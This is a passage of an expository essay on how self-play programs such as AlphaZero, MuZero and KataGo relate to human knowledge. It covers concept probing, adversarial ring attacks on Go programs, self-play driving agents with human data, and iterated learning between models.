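The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If v was 0.2 and the player won, this is (1 − 0.2)<sup>2</sup> = 0.64. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities are from those of the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the network gave them 0.4 and 0.6, the term is −(0.7 × log 0.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6), or about 0.79. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.61 if the network matched the search. The last term is a small penalty on large parameters (c is 0.0001), which discourages the network from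 fitting chance patterns in the training games.

The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better games to learn from. DeepMind used a new version to generate the training games only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 test games against the best version so far.

The network learns from a search that relies on the network, so this procedure would be circular without the game result z. These results provide an outside check, and the program can generate millions of them without human input.

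### Strength with and without human games

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind then trained a larger network for about 40 days, over 29 million games. This network beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals in January 2017.

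These results show that a program can reach superhuman strength at Go without human examples, but not that human examples had made earlier programs play worse. Silver and colleagues report two comparisons that come close to a fair test of whether they had.

In one experiment, AlphaGo Zero's developers trained a network of the same design to predict experts' moves in a collection of games from KGS, an online Go server. It chose the expert's move in 60.4 percent of test positions, better than any earlier program, and it remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting professionals' moves and the winners of their games. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The researchers take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero's strategy may differ in kind from human play. But the other network had only imitated experts, including their mistakes, and had never improved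 through self-play. The comparison therefore shows that self-play beats imitation, but not whether self-play works better without human games to start from.

The match against AlphaGo Master is more informative, because Master started from human games and then trained with the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero. But Master also kept the handcrafted features of earlier versions and, like them, estimated who was ahead by quickly playing positions out to the end. The match therefore doesn't show that the human games alone caused Master's defeat.

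Judging by the programs' Elo ratings, any handicap from human examples was small compared with the gains from better engineering. AlphaGo Lee was rated 3,739, Master 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185, on a scale where a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four. DeepMind gained more than 1,100 points between Lee and Master while still using human games, mainly, it seems, through better design. In a separate test, two changes to the network's architecture added around 600 points each. The further gain from Master to AlphaGo Zero was 327 points.

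### AlphaZero in chess and shogi

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi. Because both games can end in a draw, the new program, AlphaZero, estimates the expected result, counting a draw as 0. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the symmetry of Go, in which rotating or reflecting the board gives an equivalent position. Chess lacks this symmetry, so AlphaZero did not use it. AlphaZero also updated a single network continuously instead of waiting for a new version to win a test match. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game with almost identical settings, then had each one play 100 games against a strong program.

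| Game | Opponent | Training time | Training games | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 9 hours | 44 million | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 12 hours | 24 million | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 34 hours | 21 million | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games in parallel. A person who played ten games of chess a day for eighty years would complete fewer than 300,000, so AlphaZero's practice amounted to about 150 such lifetimes.

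Stockfish, which had won the main computer chess championship in 2016, is a useful opponent for judging human knowledge because it contained so much of it. It scored positions using features that people had designed, such as pawn structure and king safety, and examined about 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 and chose them far more selectively. The programs ran on different hardware, so the match is not an exact test of which one evaluated positions better. But AlphaZero's lead despite searching so much less suggests that it had learned to evaluate positions better than Stockfish's handmade formula did. Stockfish was already much stronger than any person, though, so human concepts were good enough for superhuman chess once a machine could apply them fast enough.

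### Rediscovered moves

AlphaGo Zero never saw human play, but the early course of its training was quite familiar. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, as beginners do. After 19 hours it played for territory and influence and could tell which groups of stones would survive. After 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. The divergence premise therefore needs qualification, since an unqualified version implies that the program should have ended up with a game human players hardly recognised.

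AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go students memorise. At one stage it favoured a sequence that professionals often play, but it later preferred a variation they had not known. It also learned in a different order from humans. Human beginners learn in their first lessons about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can zigzag across the entire board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This may be because a teacher can explain a ladder in a sentence, whereas a program that learns from results has to work it out from many long sequences of moves. The researchers themselves just call the difference surprising.

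AlphaZero's chess openings also overlapped with those of human players. Silver and colleagues looked at the twelve openings that each appeared in more than 100,000 human games in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all twelve and played each of them frequently at some point in its training.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

A program could play the same moves as humans for different reasons, so McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network itself in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Each of the network's 20 main layers converts a chess position into 16,384 numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The researchers wanted to know whether a simple formula could extract human concepts from these numbers.

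They took 100,000 positions from human games and computed the value of each concept in each position. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish, including material (the worth of each side's pieces), mobility and king safety. The researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player has both bishops. Then, for each concept, each layer and each stage of training, they fitted a linear probe:

estimated value of the concept = **w** · **h** + b

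Here **h** is the list of activations, **w** a list of weights and b a constant. For yes/no concepts, they converted the result into a probability. They penalised the weights so that most would be zero, because a more flexible formula might have computed the concept itself instead of detecting it in the network. They tested each probe on 30,000 positions it had not seen. For numerical concepts, the test score was r<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average every time. As controls, they fitted some probes to the bare board position, to see what the network had added. They fitted others to random numbers, to check that probes did not succeed regardless of the data.

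The probes recovered many human concepts. From training step 64,000 of a million onwards, a probe at the tenth layer could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an r<sup>2</sup> above 0.75. Another could detect with high accuracy whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network encoded something about the opponent's next move before any search began.

AlphaZero did not start with these concepts. Many became easier to recover from the network starting at about 32,000 training steps, around the time its opening moves were also changing rapidly. In another analysis, McGrath and colleagues used human concepts to predict the network's value estimate. Material began to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000. The relative worth of the pieces settled near textbook values after 128,000 steps. Before seeing these results, the former world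 champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between versions from different stages, and his observations closely fit the measurements. He noticed that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, and that the one at 32,000 steps had largely corrected this but underestimated attacks on its king.

A probe can show only that activations correlate with a concept. The network may, for example, encode something that usually accompanies king safety without representing king safety, and it may not use the information the probe finds. Some concepts were hard to recover, especially those about pawns, and a few probes failed completely. More fundamentally, McGrath and colleagues could find only concepts that somebody had already defined, so this method could not have discovered an idea new to people.

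Even with these limits, the result counts against a strong version of the divergence premise. AlphaZero had no access to human games, yet much of what it learned corresponds to concepts in chess books. These concepts probably help any player, human or machine, win at chess, and are unlikely to be mere habits of human culture.

### Five centuries of openings

McGrath and colleagues also compared how openings developed in AlphaZero's training and in human chess. They measured variety in bits, where one bit corresponds to two equally likely choices and each further bit doubles the number. An untrained network treats White's 20 possible first moves alike, which gives 4.32 bits. After a million steps, variety in three training runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely moves. Human openings became more varied over time. Recorded games from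 before 1800 contain only 0.33 bits, because nearly every player began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century, top-level play had reached 1.87 bits, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves.

The final figures are not directly comparable, because AlphaZero's training added random exploration that kept some probability on every move, and only 135 games survive from before 1800. Still, the trends ran in opposite directions. Human players started with one inherited move and took centuries to try the alternatives properly, which supports a modest version of the restriction premise. But that move was good, and AlphaZero soon adopted it too.

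In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black can reply by advancing a pawn to challenge the bishop or by bringing out the other knight, which is called the Berlin defence. Experts long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the highest level and it became fashionable. AlphaZero settled on the Berlin in two of four training runs, with probabilities of 93 and 89 percent, and on the traditional pawn move in the other two, with probabilities of 89 and 86 percent. Learning without human examples therefore did not consistently lead it to the move that experts had undervalued.

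The four runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting points. McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so either choice is reasonable. When a game has several good moves, a self-taught program may depart from human practice in one run and agree with it in another. To show that a departure came from the lack of human examples rather than from chance, researchers would need to see it in repeated runs.

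### Finding concepts that human games lack

Schut and colleagues instead looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not have. They began with positions in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The ideas needed to choose between those moves are likely to be difficult, and the program is likely to have learned them late.

From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. Schut and colleagues looked for a concept vector, a list of weights **w** that gives the positions in the preferred line a score at least as high as the corresponding positions in the inferior lines:

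**w** · **h**<sup>+</sup> ≥ **w** · **h**<sup>−</sup>

Here **h**<sup>+</sup> and **h**<sup>−</sup> are the network's activations for the preferred and inferior positions. If a plan aims to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. Among the vectors that meet these conditions, the researchers chose the one whose weights have the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most weights at zero. They assumed that the network represents concepts as simple directions of this kind, so they may have missed concepts represented in other ways.

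This produces far too many candidates, and many describe something familiar or apply to only one position. The researchers first filtered out concepts that could not be taught to another program. For the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on the rest, and compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

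The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from the main patterns in each set of activations. A concept counted as novel only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did, for every number of patterns the researchers tried. This removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every thousand candidates, about 24 were teachable, and 17 or 18 of those were also novel.

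To check whether there was anything new to find, the researchers had compared the rank of the network's activations for AlphaZero's games and for human games. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of data varies, and they treated it as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. In the 19th layer, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 percent. The raw positions had nearly the same rank (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games), so the difference arose inside the network.

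This is suggestive, but the result may instead reflect how AlphaZero's network was trained. The network processed both sets of positions, but it had trained only on its own games. It may represent positions like those in its games in finer detail, whether or not they contain ideas that people lack. The novelty filter has the same weakness because it relies on the same activations.

### Teaching grandmasters

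A better test is whether the concepts were new to strong players and could help them. Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the human scale. Each player first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's move and calculations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

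| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 16 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four players improved, but they were tested on very few puzzles. The first three had twelve puzzles in each phase and the fourth had sixteen, so their gains amount to five, three, two and one more correct answers. Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

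The study had no control group of grandmasters who solved the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's explanations, so some of the gain may come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of good chess. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its moves are usually good, but a player who had only learned to guess the program's moves would also have scored better. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but chose another, which counted as an error even though they had evidently understood part of the idea. Checking whether any of the four won more games afterwards would have been a better outside test, though an improvement would have been hard to detect with so few players.

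One of the puzzles helps explain what "new" meant. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack from another square, which provoked a pawn move near the black king, and then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one important continuation, the weakness left by the pawn lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Chess players have long provoked weaknesses with bishops and sacrificed queens, but the plan that combined the two seemed new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and two of the four in the final phase.

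Another concept involved gaining space and keeping pieces active instead of winning back a lost pawn. The teaching apparently failed in this case, since a grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle missed it in a later one. Schut and colleagues suspect habit was the cause. Human players learn rules for the opening, such as controlling the centre and bringing the king to safety, and these influence which ideas they consider. AlphaZero never learned these as explicit rules, so it could ignore them whenever its calculations favoured something else. They admit this is speculation, but it fits the grandmasters' comments. One described a plan as "not natural" even while explaining why it worked.

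### Did tradition hold players back?

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to judge professional players' moves over several decades. The quality of the moves rose after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Players also made more moves that had not occurred before in the recorded games, and these novel moves became more closely associated with good play. Since the players' memory and powers of calculation had not improved, this suggests that they had been overlooking good moves because of their training, and not only because they couldn't calculate far enough ahead.

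This is probably the best evidence from games for the restriction premise. It comes from real competition and suggests that professionals had been capable of better moves than they were playing. But the study compares one period with another, and over the same years players also gained programs they could train with at any time and that pointed out their mistakes immediately. The improvement may come partly from this better feedback and partly from memorising the programs' moves. Because a program also judged the moves, players who copied such programs would have scored higher even for moves whose purpose they hadn't understood.

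The improvement also does not show that players would have done better without a tradition. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to find its new corner sequences, far more than any person could play. The number of games that people can play and analyse between them may have limited professionals as much as their respect for old advice did. Players also learned the programs' new moves through cultural transmission. According to Plaat, they studied AlphaGo's games for ideas, just as earlier generations had studied the masters' games.

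In Go and chess, the independence premise holds with respect to human examples, but the divergence premise is only partly true. Programs that learned from self-play rediscovered much of what people already knew, including openings, the value of the pieces and the need to protect the king. They also discarded some of it, such as corner sequences that professionals had long relied on, and combined familiar ideas in ways that grandmasters found strange. The match results support the improvement premise for the programs' play as a whole, though opponents have since beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that would fail against ordinary amateurs. Four grandmasters also began to learn some of the programs' new ideas from a few dozen puzzles.

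## What self-play keeps from its designers, and where it fails

AlphaZero learned without seeing any human games, but people chose which games it would play, wrote the rules into the program, defined winning, designed the neural network, and had the program choose its moves by tree search. The independence premise holds only if these decisions do not bring in the limits of human culture.

### Marcus's objection

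DeepMind wrote that AlphaGo Zero had started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, rejected this description. He treats what an agent can do as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing the world, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero, and a would be little more than a rule for adjusting to rewards. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Its designers supplied the search algorithm and the tree it searches. They also built in convolution, which detects a pattern wherever it appears, and the symmetries of the Go board. Most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion four times.

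Marcus contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games, which received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that DeepMind tried this simpler program on Go and failed, and he infers that AlphaGo Zero owed some of its strength to what its designers built in. The failed trial is a guess, but the inference is plausible without it because the network's design greatly affected AlphaGo Zero's strength.

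Marcus is right that AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, but the independence premise is about inherited limits, and much of what he lists does not look like a limit. The symmetries of a Go board, for example, are the same in every culture. AlphaZero did not use those symmetries and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, though it trained on more games. Tree search is a better candidate for an inherited limit, because people chose it and the program could not replace it with something better.

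The choice of task also limits what a program can learn. A human Go player can answer questions about a position, try to lose on purpose, or play on a different-sized board. Marcus expected AlphaZero to need retraining for a new board or a new goal. He argues that its success supports predictions only about similar games, which have two players, no hidden information and no element of chance.

### MuZero

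When Marcus wrote his paper, people had to program the rules into every version of AlphaZero. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), looks ahead without using those rules. It converts the current position into a list of numbers. For each move it considers, a learned function predicts the next list and any immediate reward. The network then estimates the eventual result and which moves are worth exploring. The numbers are trained only to support accurate predictions, not to describe the board.

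MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and the same method outperformed earlier ones on Atari games. This is evidence against Marcus's prediction that a system able to handle both kinds of game would probably need more built-in machinery than the program for either kind alone. But MuZero kept the tree search that he considered vital for board games.

MuZero also still depends on a simulator that people wrote. During training, the simulator applies the rules, limits the program to legal moves in the actual position, and determines who has won. MuZero learns to predict the consequences of the rules, but people still decide what the rules are and what counts as success.

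### A learning rule that a machine discovered

People also wrote the learning rules of AlphaZero and MuZero, the formulas that determine how a network changes in response to experience. *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate this step. The researchers, who included Silver, had many agents learn in many environments and used the agents' combined experience to improve the rule that updated each agent's behaviour and predictions. The designers let this process determine what was worth predicting. Some of the resulting predictions anticipated large rewards, and others anticipated how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

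*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the paper, reports that the discovered rule, Disco57, outperformed hand-designed rules on Atari games. Disco57 also worked on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery, including the dungeon game NetHack, so its success was not limited to Atari. A version the researchers developed on more varied environments did even better.

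Marcus anticipated a related reply, that evolution is a form of learning. He answered that evolution builds prior knowledge into a creature and does not remove the need for it. Similarly, Disco57 is a built-in prior for any agent that uses it, but people did not write it. Marcus gives good reasons to think that a learner needs built-in structure, but they do not show that people have to supply it.

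People still designed the process that discovered the rule and chose the environments and rewards. Many of those environments were video games made for human players, so the rule may suit worlds designed so that progress is possible and earns points.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also produce errors that no human teacher supplied. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by the same general method as AlphaZero. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. Each adversary started with random settings and played successively stronger versions of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. When the adversaries searched ahead, they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

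The first adversary won on a technicality by inducing KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early under a strict scoring system for computer Go. The researchers prevented this with a simple restriction on passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against the restricted program, found a much more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

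Training this adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97 percent of its games against the unrestricted KataGo at 4,096 search passes per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With ten million passes per move, which would take more than an hour on expensive consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

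Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones. A professional given that advantage would normally be almost certain to win. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, an amateur could copy the strategy. Other people have used it to beat several other strong Go programs.

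KataGo could hardly have inherited this weakness from human players, who easily avoid it. It therefore fits the divergence premise. But it counts against the improvement premise, because KataGo plays far worse than an amateur in one kind of position, despite being far better than people against ordinary opponents. Go players had studied with the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

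### Why training against oneself leaves gaps

Self-play can remove such weaknesses when an improving opponent learns to punish them. Idealised versions of self-play reach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, nobody can exploit an equilibrium strategy. But a real Go program visits only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so some weaknesses may remain.

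Self-play can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock too often teaches its opponent to favour paper. Scissors then becomes the best reply, and after that rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but the program never becomes hard to beat. Wang and colleagues found a similar cycle in Go: their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade among strong Go players.

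Both players also share the same misconceptions. Suppose the network wrongly evaluates a ring of stones as safe. The player with the ring doesn't defend it, and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, and the result of the game appears to confirm the evaluation. An outside check on who won cannot correct a mistake that neither player exploits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) suggests a similar explanation, that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

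These gaps are more likely in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) describes a method that keeps a self-play program close to a running average of its earlier versions. The method helped in games where ordinary self-play cycled through the same strategies. In a game without such cycles, ordinary self-play produced the program that was hardest to exploit, and a newly trained opponent beat it only a quarter of the time.

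Longer training does not necessarily make a self-play program more adaptable. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an attacker removed selected moves from agents that had learned small games, mostly variants of poker. In the largest poker variant, this did 4.8 times as much damage as removing moves at random, and the agents did not recover with further training. This is weaker evidence than the attack on KataGo, because the attacker changed which moves the agents could make, whereas Wang and colleagues' adversary beat KataGo under the ordinary rules.

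### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, set a small share of its self-play games to start from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other repairs. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that does not rely on convolution.

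| Program | Search passes per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on further attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

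The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. The attackers differed in method and training time, so the table does not rank the repairs. Each repair worked well against attacks the program had already faced but failed against a newly trained attacker, usually because the attacker found a slightly different ring. Human players see little difference between these variations and find them no harder to defend against. Another attacker found a weakness that did not involve rings. It led the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91 percent of games at 512 passes.

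The repairs did increase the computation needed for an attack. One new attacker was trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the program from the nine-round experiment. It beat that program in 81 percent of games at 512 passes, but in only 4 percent at 4,096. The newest network tested dates from May 2024, so these results do not measure how well current versions of KataGo would resist attacks.

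The vision transformer also tested whether a human design choice had caused the weakness. Wu had suggested that convolution might be to blame, because it could lead the network to judge a group's safety by local patterns that do not extend to large rings. But the transformer, which had learned only from its own games, had the same weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 passes. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, which leaves self-play as a likely one, though the fault may lie with deep learning in general.

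They propose training against a wider range of opponents and trying methods that other researchers developed for poker and the board game Stratego. Neither approach requires human examples. A machine found KataGo's weakness, so a varied enough group of machines might also remove it. But nobody has shown that this works in Go, and Wu's repair relied partly on ring positions that human players had found online.

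### When the right answer depends on other people

More varied opponents would not solve a different problem, which arises when a program has to cooperate with people. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both drivers keep to their left or both to their right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they collide and each scores −1. If a proportion p of drivers keep right, the average scores are:

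keeping right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

keeping left: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

If 60 percent of the agents happen to keep right early in training, keeping right scores 0.2 on average and keeping left scores −0.2. The agents learn to keep right more often, which increases the advantage until they all do it. If only 40 percent keep right at first, they all end up keeping left. Both conventions give a perfect score in self-play, so the reward gives the agents no reason to learn the one people use. An agent that learned to keep left would crash into every human driver who keeps right.

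Go does not have this problem, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees the same result against any opponent. A player may have several equally good moves, like Black's two replies in the Ruy Lopez, but can choose between them without knowing the opponent's customs. On the narrow road, the best choice depends on what other people do as well as on the rules, so a program that has never observed people lacks part of the information it needs, however long it trains.

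Marcus had named Diplomacy as a game that makes demands Go does not. Its seven players compete for control of Europe and need allies to succeed. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that agents trained by self-play in Diplomacy can develop conventions that work among themselves but transfer poorly to human partners. The same happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Researchers have made Diplomacy agents better partners by keeping their play close to a model of human play.

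*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, reports a similar problem in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players make soup together in a small kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, because their strategies relied on partners acting as they did. Agents trained with a model of human players cooperated better with people.

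### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an agent needs to fit in with human drivers. They built their simulator from nine-second traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. Each scene supplied the road layout and each road user's starting point and destination. During training, copies of one network controlled every road user in the scene. An agent received +1 for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving.

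For the versions with human data, the researchers first trained a separate network, the anchor, to imitate recordings of expert drivers in Waymo's cars. Two hundred scenes provided 30 minutes of driving. They then fixed the anchor and added a penalty to the self-play loss:

loss = self-play loss + λ × average of Σ τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

For each action a, τ(a) is the probability that the anchor would choose it and π(a) is the probability that the agent would. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are equal for every action. If the anchor would brake with probability 0.8 and continue with probability 0.2, while the agent would brake with probability 0.2 and continue with probability 0.8, the sum would be 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.83. The researchers set λ to 0.075, so the penalty would be about 0.06. An agent can therefore depart from the anchor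 when the extra reward exceeds the penalty.

To test an agent, the researchers put it in control of one car and replayed the recorded movements of everyone else. A run scored 1 if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The table gives average scores on 200 unfamiliar scenes, which they chose because the car's recorded path crossed those of many other road users. They ran each scene ten times.

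| Maps used in self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.425 | 0.361 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 0.897 | 0.886 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.935 |

Greater variety in the training scenes improved the success rate much more than human examples did. An agent trained on 100 maps succeeded in about 60 percent of runs, and adding half an hour of human driving raised that to about 72 percent. An agent trained on 50,000 maps with no human driving succeeded in about 91 percent of runs, and adding the same half hour raised that by only about two percentage points.

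These scenes were unusually difficult. On 10,000 ordinary ones, the best agents scored 0.967 without human driving data and 0.968 with 30 minutes of it. The scores were nearly equal because the human data reduced collisions from 2.7 to 2.0 percent of runs but increased departures from the road from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The clearest benefit was in collisions that the agent itself caused, which fell from 2.1 to 0.7 percent.

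Human data also changed how the agents drove. Agents trained without it reached their destinations in 38 steps on average, often swerving around other cars, while those trained with it took 64 steps, left larger gaps and gave way at junctions. The reward did not specify any of this polite driving, so the agents must have learned it from the anchor.

More human driving data did not always help. Three hours produced lower scores than 30 minutes at every map count except 50,000, although the three-hour anchor drove better on its own. Cornelisse and colleagues do not explain this. Chance in training may be part of the reason, since they list only one random seed and their margins of error are no larger than 2,000 test runs alone would produce. They also reused the same anchor for every map count, so a fault in it could have lowered all four scores. Even the anchor trained on 30 hours drove poorly,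 scoring 0.666 on ordinary scenes, and the researchers consider anchor quality a limiting factor. With 50,000 maps, an agent with this anchor got the highest score on the difficult scenes, 0.949.

Imitation alone scored lower overall than self-play. A leading imitation model trained on Waymo's full collection, equivalent to 52 days of driving, scored 0.654 on the ordinary scenes. It lost points mostly because it often failed to reach the destination. It caused collisions in 1.6 percent of runs, fewer than self-play without human driving data but more than self-play with half an hour of it.

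The replay test measures cooperation with people only roughly, because recorded drivers cannot react and some drive into a car that was not in that position in the recording. The researchers also tested the agents among simulated cars that follow simple rules and slow down for traffic ahead. There, on the difficult scenes with 50,000 maps, the agent scored 0.893 without human driving data and 0.890 with 30 minutes of it. The advantage of human data in the replay test may therefore come partly from matching the timing of the recordings. Nobody has yet tested these agents on real roads.

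Even the agents with "no human data" got their starting points and destinations from human journeys. A car therefore often began and ended in the lane a person had chosen, which probably helped it learn which side of the road to use. GIGAFLOW, an earlier self-play driving system, used no human demonstrations, but its designers had to tune nine separate reward terms to give it the guidance on natural driving that Cornelisse and colleagues took from recordings.

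In driving, an agent can learn stopping distances from simulated practice without watching anyone, because they depend on physics. But who goes first at a junction depends on what local drivers expect, and an agent that learns only from copies of itself may settle on a different rule.

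## Models that learn from the output of other models

A Go program that plays against itself produces its own training data, but the rules of the game determine who won. Language models also learn from machine-generated data, often without a comparable check. Developers train small "student" models on the answers of larger "teacher" models, and the web pages they collect for training include text written by earlier models. If developers keep only output that passes a proof checker or a program's tests, the new model still gets feedback from a source other than a model. Otherwise it learns what another model was likely to write, which amounts to cultural transmission between machines.

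### Iterated learning

Research on the evolution of language offers a model of this situation, called iterated learning. A learner sees some examples, forms a hypothesis about what produced them, and uses that hypothesis to produce examples for the next learner, who does the same. Simon Kirby introduced the model in 2001 to study how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends. Their learners start with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis, and update it by Bayes' rule:

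P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. P(h) is the prior, P(d | h) is the probability of seeing the data if the hypothesis is true, and P(d) is the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses. A learner who samples picks each hypothesis with its updated probability, P(h | d), so one who is 70 percent sure of a hypothesis adopts it 70 percent of the time. If all the learners sample and share the same prior, the chance that a learner far down the chain holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability, whatever the first teacher believed.

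Suppose there are two languages, A and B, and learners give A a prior of 0.7 and B a prior of 0.3. Each pupil hears a single utterance, which fits the teacher's language with probability 0.9. The pupil's updated probability for A is:

after an utterance that fits A: (0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) = 0.955

after an utterance that fits B: (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.206

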